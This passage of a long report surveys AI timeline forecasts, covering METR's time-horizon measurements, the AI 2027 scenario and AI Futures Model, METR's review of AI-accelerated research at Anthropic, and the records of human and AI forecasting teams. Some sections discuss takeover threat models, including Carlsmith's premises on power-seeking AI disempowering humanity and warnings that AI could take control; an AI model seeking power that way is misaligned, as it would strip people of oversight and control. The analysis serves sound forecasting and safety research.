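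Algorithms were probably only about half the problem. Alexander thought Cotra had been close on spending and prices, and she was roughly right about the size of the largest run in 2025. But she expected spending growth to slow after that, with compute in the largest run growing about 1.9 times a year, compared with Epoch's figure of 3.6 in Alexander's comparison. Her growth rates were too low by a factor of about two for compute and slightly more than two for algorithms, and these errors multiply. Over five years, her medium-horizon rates would raise effective compute about 130-fold, compared with 140,000-fold at Epoch's rate.

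Crox applied such corrections to Davidson's model, which had put full automation of the economy around 2040. Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. He then assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the work in AI research, which cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This assumption alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. After he allowed for growth to slow as costs rise, his scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

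The growth rates are based on measurements, but the 2.5% is a judgement. Crox acknowledges that it is hard to support with data and that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would substantially change the result. Treating algorithms as a simple multiplier is also risky, because an improvement that helps one generation of models may not help the next. His update therefore gives good reason to think Davidson's original date was too late, but weaker reason to think 2030 is right.

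Karnofsky had also given transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, but he raised this to more than 50% by about 2031 in a discussion that Yudkowsky (2025) started with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Karnofsky argued that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had already been enough to justify urgent action, so a poor forecast needn't have led to poor grants. Yudkowsky thinks the long timelines did influence the grants, and that his own 2021 criticism was clearly right.

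It is too early to say whether Cotra's or Yudkowsky's dates were better. Yudkowsky never published a formal forecast, but in 2017 he made a half-serious bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030. One participant in the discussion thought Cotra's forecast would prove closer than the one Yudkowsky implied if AI able to replace humanity arrives after 2037, and he gave that a 45% chance.

### Where the authors went

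Most of the people behind the reports have left the foundation. Karnofsky left in 2024. Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Davidson moved to Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. By 2024 Cotra had become a senior programme officer.

The foundation also paid others for such work, including $188,558 for Epoch to do its own "worldview investigations". The newest timelines report on Open Philanthropy's 2024 reading list is Davidson's, from 2023. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving still does this kind of research.

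## How does the AI Futures Project forecast, and why do its dates move?

Cotra estimated how much effective compute a transformative AI would need by comparing machines with the human brain. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project keeps the idea of a compute requirement but estimates it from how fast existing models are improving. For most of the project's history, he and his colleagues have measured that improvement with METR's time horizon.

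### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted to compare GPT-2 with later models that write complex programs. No single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the later models, so METR combined three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. One set contains 66 fragments of software work that each take a developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

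METR measures how long human experts take to do each task, which puts all the tasks on one scale. It then has a model attempt tasks of many lengths and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure is nearly 11 times the second, which means the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It would fail half the tasks as long as its 50% horizon, but should still complete about 40% of tasks twice that length. The 80% figure is more useful to an employer who needs dependable work.

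METR's measurements become less reliable as models improve. The upper end of its range for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the 50% point, so a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours.

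METR's tasks also have clear right answers, unlike much paid work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that models can complete only much shorter tasks in practice.

### From the trend to *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI coding agents speed up AI research until machines far surpass people. They wrote it one period at a time, then discarded the first version and started again. It has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was already known for such work. In 2021 he had written a forecast of the years to 2026 that Alexander thought mostly right, although it dated American limits on chip exports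 to China about two years too late.

The date in the scenario depends on when AI companies get a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. To estimate this, the forecasters extended the time horizon trend to the length of task they thought such a coder could handle. They then adjusted for changes in the growth of compute and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

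That last adjustment can move the forecast by about three years. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes in April 2025, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, which is about 16 doublings away. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the coder arrives after about 73 months, in 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives after about 37 months, in 2028.

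In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model's curve shapes, and the second curve in this example shows why they can be criticised. Once a forecaster has chosen this shape, the data have little influence on the date. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months and the starting point hardly matters. An AI system that began with a horizon of 15 billionths of a second would need 36 more doublings than one that began at 15 minutes, but would reach ten working years only eight months later.

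The AI Futures Project has kept the accelerating curve. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that some AI system will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the trend must at some point rise without limit. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when the bend will start or how sharp it will be. The project's website now lets readers choose a steady exponential instead.

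In their largest correction, they decided that they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Mostly for that reason, their model's date for full coding automation moved about three to five years later.

The title also misled readers about what the authors believed. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, although the model had given Lifland December 2028. FutureSearch, whose forecasters worked on the same timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

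### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model simulates AI development in three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, and the model still estimates its arrival date mainly by extending METR's trend.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The third stage ends with superintelligence. In some simulations this takes months, while in others progress stalls until companies obtain more compute.

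Throughout, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Two things limit this loop. Erdil points out that experiments need compute, so once coding takes little time, speeding it up further adds little. New ideas also become harder to find as a field matures, and the loop speeds up on its own only if AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this.

The simulation runs many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The authors say that only some of those values come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Each author then adjusts the output by judgement. With Lifland's inputs, the simulation put the arrival of an automated coder in late 2030, but he moved his median to mid-2032 because he suspected mistakes in the model and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress.

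In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on the time horizon, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, and each forecaster now decides how to weight the three methods.

The first addition, which gets the most weight, is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 is no help at all, so the authors track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

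months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would therefore take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which from August 2026 is May 2028. If the current uplift was instead 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the date moves to May 2029. If it was 2 but the doubling time is 3.5 months, the date moves to November 2027.

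The evidence for these inputs is thin. In surveys, Anthropic's employees raised their estimate of the uplift from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which at face value implies a doubling time of two months. The project's forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the company's newest model was ahead of its long-run trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again. They accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that a constant exaggeration would not change the growth rate much. METR (2026) had reviewed a staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

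The other new method uses revenue. The project estimates that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. It extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first gets an automated coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift because companies report it, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

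### How the dates moved

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Start of runaway AI progress (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | First forecast, published with *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Less speed-up from AI before it automates all coding |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster; strong new models |
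| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | New uplift and revenue methods; automated coder slightly sooner than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. A superhuman AI researcher comes after an automated coder, which makes the last move larger than it looks. The authors also clarified in August that their dates assume AI companies go as fast as technically possible, which only some of them had assumed before.

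The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two kinds of reason for its earlier dates. The first is new data from METR, whose revised measurements showed a faster trend and led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. The second is a lower target. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower target alone brings the date forward by about six months, more than a third of his total move.

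### Grading their own scenario

The project also measures the pace of real progress against the scenario in *AI 2027*. In its first grading, it found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would bring an automated coder in 2028. In August 2026 it put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. It calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%.

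The 65% is an average of very different results. According to Second Thoughts, the uplift to AI research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and most of the average came from benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, and one of the authors replied that it had since passed the prediction. The AI Futures Project attributed the low uplift grade partly to its own baseline. It said the scenario's figure for early 2025 was too high because the scenario came out before METR's study showing that AI slowed some programmers down.

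The August range doesn't clearly show an improvement on 65%, because the authors dropped some old predictions before calculating it. They also recorded some predictions as wrong. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey they had chosen to track public interest in AI showed no increase.

### METR inside Anthropic

The 17% figure showed how little anyone outside the companies knew about uplift. METR then got a chance to look from inside Anthropic, where the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic paid them nothing but gave them free use of its models, which they used mostly to analyse data.

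They held about 15 interviews and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and records of spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. In return for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown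 Calls* (2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of the case.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

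The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's analysis choices, and is 1.4 when METR counts models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier models scored below their actual ability, or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the earlier scores were too low, they explain part of the apparent acceleration.

Unreleased models also raise the figure. Anthropic finished training three between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5. This may help explain why Epoch's index, which covers public models, shows steady progress in 2026 rather than a new acceleration.

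METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Staff who used the best internal model reported working about 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure came from quick polls on the messaging service Slack, and that one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers, with only early signs of AI doing research alone.

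The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the work.

Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in the private version of the same report, and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they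 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How forecasters responded

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would be able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the group urgently called for one.

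They estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is close to what 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's index figure would give. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large in November. The estimate also put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whose uplift prediction had received a low grade a few months before.

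Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the finding into a date. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gave late 2027, and the uplift that employees report gave mid-2028.

They also kept only those runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate, and the median date in these runs was February 2027. This result deserves the least weight. Such runs were rare, so the new date comes from a small and extreme part of a model that had just failed a test. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the dates became later.

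The evidence is uncertain, which affects how far anyone should move their forecast. If the true acceleration is 1.3 and AI causes 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.24, which would be a much smaller surprise.

Other people changed their forecasts too, though not always by as much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Paul Christiano, who started AI Impacts with Grace, now warns that AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thought the report should not have surprised anyone who had listened to what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress.

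### Responsiveness or a flexible model?

The AI Futures Project's model cannot fit every possible result, since it gave the November finding a probability of less than 4%. The project had published its probabilities in advance, and it reported the miss. Few organisations that forecast AI have exposed themselves to such a direct failure.

The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that changes to its model had moved its dates more than new data had. At the time, Kokotajlo felt that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the new model, which gave a later date. Eleven months later he is back near his original view. If he had ignored the model, his forecast would have moved less and would probably have been closer to what he believes now.

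The agreement between methods in August was also weaker support than it seemed. Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, but he had guessed the inputs for all three himself, and the authors conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Thomas Kwa of METR had shown in February how much the forecast depends on the modeller, when he reduced the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

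Lifland's published range is a more useful guide to the size of the moves. In December 2025 he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. If his new forecast is right, the automated coder will arrive close to the early end of that range. A forecaster should expect this about one time in ten, so it would not discredit him. Readers who remembered only "2032" missed how uncertain his forecast was.

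The November forecast can be checked within about a year if companies keep developing AI at full speed. If they agree to the pause its authors are asking for, nobody will find out whether the 2027 date was right.

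## How do professional forecasting teams answer questions about AI?

Samotsvety, the team Lifland helped found, answers clients' questions about AI without a simulation. Each member estimates a probability, and one of them combines the estimates. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's research, and the platform Metaculus sell similar work by their own forecasters.

Clients come to Samotsvety because of its tournament record. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland won Foretell's 2020 and 2021 seasons as a team. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives their 2021 score as −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for the tournament's professional forecasters. These are relative Brier scores, so a negative score is better than the other participants' scores. On Good Judgment's public forecasting site, twelve Samotsvety members had Brier scores 18% to 37% lower than the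 median forecaster's. Samotsvety recruited people partly for such scores, so some of that margin is probably luck.

### One commission from start to finish

In 2022 the FTX Foundation asked Samotsvety to estimate the probability of AGI within 20 years, the probability of AGI by 2100, and the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if someone developed AGI by 2070. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

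People can score a forecast only if they can later agree on whether the event happened, so the wording matters. Two observers could easily disagree about whether AI had changed the world as profoundly as the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI required. Samotsvety worded a question more precisely in March 2022, when it estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear attack on London within a month. The answer would be zero if no weapon hit the city by 10 April. Otherwise it would be the percentage of Londoners who died, reduced to allow for sensible people who had already left (Samotsvety, 2022).

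Forecasters usually split such a question into parts. For London, Samotsvety's combined estimates were a 0.067% chance of nuclear war between Russia and NATO that month, an 18% chance that a weapon would then hit London, a 25% chance that a well-informed person would fail to leave in time, and a 78% chance that someone still there would die. Multiplying these gives about 24 deaths per million people. A nuclear expert who reviewed the work estimated a risk about ten times higher. Samotsvety attributed most of the gap to disagreement over whether people would get out in time and to how the expert had averaged other people's estimates.

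By the time of the FTX questions, members had discussed Carlsmith's report, and about five of them had some expertise in AI. Lifland sent each member a survey, and eleven replied. For each question he dropped the highest and lowest answers and combined the other nine. He published the results in September 2022 without the members' reasons, because they had no time to write them up.

| Question | Combined answer | Range of answers | Five members from outside the effective altruism movement |
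|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 77% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% | 23% |

The last column covers members who were not highly engaged in effective altruism when they joined. People in this movement try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many treat AI risk as a priority.

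### Why the combining rule matters

When forecasters on a team disagree widely, the team's answer depends heavily on how it combines their forecasts. If three members answer 4%, 25% and 98%, the median is 25% and the mean is about 42%.

Samotsvety uses the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three answers become 0.042, 0.33 and 49. Multiplying them gives 0.68, and the cube root of that is 0.88. Odds of 0.88 equal a probability of 0.88 ÷ 1.88, or about 47%.

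This rule gives great weight to answers near 0% or 100%. If the third forecaster said 99.9% instead of 98%, their odds would rise from 49 to 999 and the combined answer from 47% to 71%. The ordinary average would rise by less than one percentage point, and the median would stay at 25%.

Samotsvety drops the highest and lowest answers before combining the rest, because one odd estimate can shift a small panel's result considerably. In the London forecast, the eight estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 deaths per million. The combined figure was 24 without the extremes and 3.1 with them. When Samotsvety updated its nuclear forecasts that October, it found an error in its own aggregation and warned readers that its results were sensitive to each forecast.

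The rule for combining forecasts matters much less when forecasters agree. In January 2023, eight team members' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%. The ordinary average was 31% and the geometric mean of odds was 30%.

### The update for Epoch

Epoch had requested those January forecasts for a review of AI timelines. Under the definition Samotsvety adapted from Metaculus, AGI arrives when a system can pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine apart from people. The AI would have to compete against someone with better general knowledge than 95% of the population, who could also consult experts. This is easier to score than the FTX definition. But an AI might transform the economy long before it could fool determined judges, so Samotsvety told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit", which made it vaguer.

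On average, the Samotsvety members gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their average date for a 50% chance was 2041, although six of the eight named 2039 or earlier. Four months before, in September, the team had given only a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Samotsvety described its old figures as "a bit lower", but the rise from 32% to about 50% is large. Part of it may come from the new definition of AGI.

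The members' other reasons were that they had spent more time on the arguments and on using the latest AI systems, and that they now relied less on base rates and more on thinking through how AI would develop year by year. The 2030 figure also depended on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

The team published 95% intervals with these averages, but the intervals measure only how much the eight members disagreed. For the date by which AGI is 90% likely, the interval runs from 2008 to 2320. The formula produced 2008 because a few members had named dates in the 2200s, although nobody thought AGI might have arrived in 2008.

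### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Good Judgment ran a larger project on Carlsmith's argument. The FTX Future Fund began it, and after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took it over with a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with AI expertise, gave probabilities on their own, which keeps people from anchoring on the first number they hear. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their answers, and other superforecasters joined. The final figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts in May 2023.

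In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compared superforecasters' estimates for the premises with his own. Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, and all concern events by 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
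| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

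The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps and far less worried about the later ones. They thought people would probably build dangerous systems but stop them from taking over. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on the last step because he regards it as mostly a question of ethics. Without that step, the figures in the table give about 5.4% for him and 0.5% for the superforecasters, so the gap doesn't depend on it.

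The forecasters' overall figure doesn't match their answers to the separate steps. After discussion, the overall figure rose from 0.3% to 1%, while the product of the median answers to the steps fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. The median for each step can come from a different person, so the product needn't match anyone's view.

The superforecasters also gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200 at 6%, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. Samotsvety gave 38% on a similar question, but its estimate covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

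Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat, because the written reviews hadn't changed his mind and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions this remote. But he acknowledged that he would have become more confident if they had given higher numbers, so to be consistent he had to lower his estimate at least a little when they gave lower ones.

### Metaculus and the Swift Centre

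Metaculus sells access to its Pro Forecasters. According to *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), they need high scores, at least 75 resolved questions and at least a year of experience, and Metaculus looks for people who explain their forecasts in writing. For that project, a commission on nuclear risk, the forecasters answered questions in a private section of the site, explained their reasoning in comments, met for two live discussions and could update their forecasts until the questions closed.

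Anyone can answer Metaculus's public questions, including the one on AGI that journalists often quote. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports nearly 2,000 answers to it, which in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In late July, Metaculus's own list of questions put the 50% date at October 2032. The question's definition of AGI requires robotic skill but not long independent work or new scientific ideas. An AI could therefore meet the definition without being able to do most office jobs, or be able to do those jobs and still fail on robotics.

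Of the sixteen members Samotsvety lists, two also forecast for the Swift Centre, another forecasting organisation, and eight are Good Judgment superforecasters. When two of these panels agree, the agreement may come partly from people who belong to both.

### Does the skill carry over to AI?

Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that closed within a year. For questions like these, forecasters can look up how often similar events happened before, but AGI has no past cases to count.

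On technical questions, the evidence does not show that superforecasters have a clear advantage over subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

Forecasting teams' methods may be unusually bad for predicting AI. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this as a miss. Forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it a little, which works badly if a single cause, such as growing compute, keeps pushing progress above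 that rate. Some experts he spoke to reply that all these misses may be one mistake repeated, since AI abilities tend to rise together.

Forecasters who know AI well may be biased towards expecting AGI soon, because people who expect it soon are more likely to take an interest in AI. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, which Lifland says tilted the group towards effective altruism. He separately combined the answers of the five members from outside the movement. They were slightly less confident than the whole group of AGI within 20 years and slightly more confident of it by 2100. They put the chance of catastrophe at 23%, compared with 38% for the whole group. This suggests that the group's membership biased its estimates of danger more than its dates. The evidence is weak, though, because the method dropped the highest and lowest of the five answers, leaving only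 three, and all five members had attended the same kind of discussions as their colleagues.

Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, on a definition very close to the FTX Foundation's. Samotsvety gave 32% for a date almost thirty years earlier. Differences in who joined each panel could explain much of the gap, but so could differences in what they knew. The superforecasters badly underestimated spending on training runs, which suggests that some had missed facts that people close to the field already knew.

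Lifland trusts a few individuals who have spent years on the subject, such as Cotra and Carlsmith, more than his own team. He ranks the team above superforecasters in general, though he admits he is biased. He gives little weight to Metaculus's public forecasts on AI, and guesses that fewer than 20% of the people who made them had done reading equivalent to Carlsmith's report.

### AI systems as forecasters

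Clients can now ask an AI for a forecast instead of a team of forecasters. For the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system split the research among several AI agents, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, but none of these forecasts can be checked until 2040.

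Most automated forecasting systems consist of a language model and a program that guides it through the research. According to the Hindustan Times, Mantic feeds its system specialised data from behind paywalls, while Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their records. Companies can also rerun a system on past events, using only the data available at the time, to compare different instructions. Human forecasters can't be tested this way because they remember what happened. The models may also contain information about what happened, and if any later information gets in, the test makes the system look better than it is.

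*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that, in mid-2025, the best models had better Brier scores than the crowd but still did significantly worse than expert forecasters.

The main public comparison since then is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its software writes some questions from economic, conflict and other data, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Participants answer different sets of questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty. According to Epoch AI, a perfect forecaster would score 100% on the resulting scale and an uninformed guess scores 50%.

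In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the start-up Cassi AI ranked first, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often need judgment about one-off events. The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so the result supports a tie more than a win for AI.

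Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which its Pros and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten bots trailed the Pros by about 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Four of the ten Pros still each beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the ten-bot team, trailing the Pros by 12 points.

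A bot won the summer Metaculus Cup in September, though in July the site's users had put the chance of any bot winning at 15%. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says they are now close. Metaculus has since launched its own AI forecasting tool, Autocast.

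### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputes the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters in the ForecastBench comparison gave their answers in 2024, and that they answered none of the same questions as the newer AI systems. The comparison therefore relies on an adjustment for question difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute agrees becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

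In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters complain that many ForecastBench questions concern financial and other data that AI can process in bulk. One forecaster adds that if enough AI systems enter, one of them will eventually beat the human score by chance.

The objection about different questions doesn't apply to Metaculus's test. Hatch responds that Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment superforecasters, who are selected separately and work in teams. That is true, but Good Judgment hasn't shown that its superforecasters would beat the Pros. It also sells human forecasts and is building AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to a contest on identical questions and says none has responded.

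Another criticism concerns the market questions, where participants can see the current market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it, so a system that copied the price would have outscored most of them. A system may match superforecasters on these questions partly by recognising when to keep the market's estimate, which it could not do on a question with no market.

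Many policy questions are like this, and they are often conditional. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. If a government is more likely to restrict AI after a serious accident, restrictions will tend to coincide with danger, even if they reduce it. The experts think an AI could separate the effect of restrictions from the danger that prompts them by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, which would take people too long. To test this, they are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved position, change one thing and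 see what happens.

People already ask AI forecasting systems about AI's future. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania livestreamed with Metaculus's product director and asked Autocast whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Alexander would like to use such systems to choose between policies for reducing that risk, but they too have underestimated AI progress. He asked the institute's experts whether telling a system to assume fast progress would help. They said the system would only raise its estimates on every AI question, without working out what fast progress would imply.

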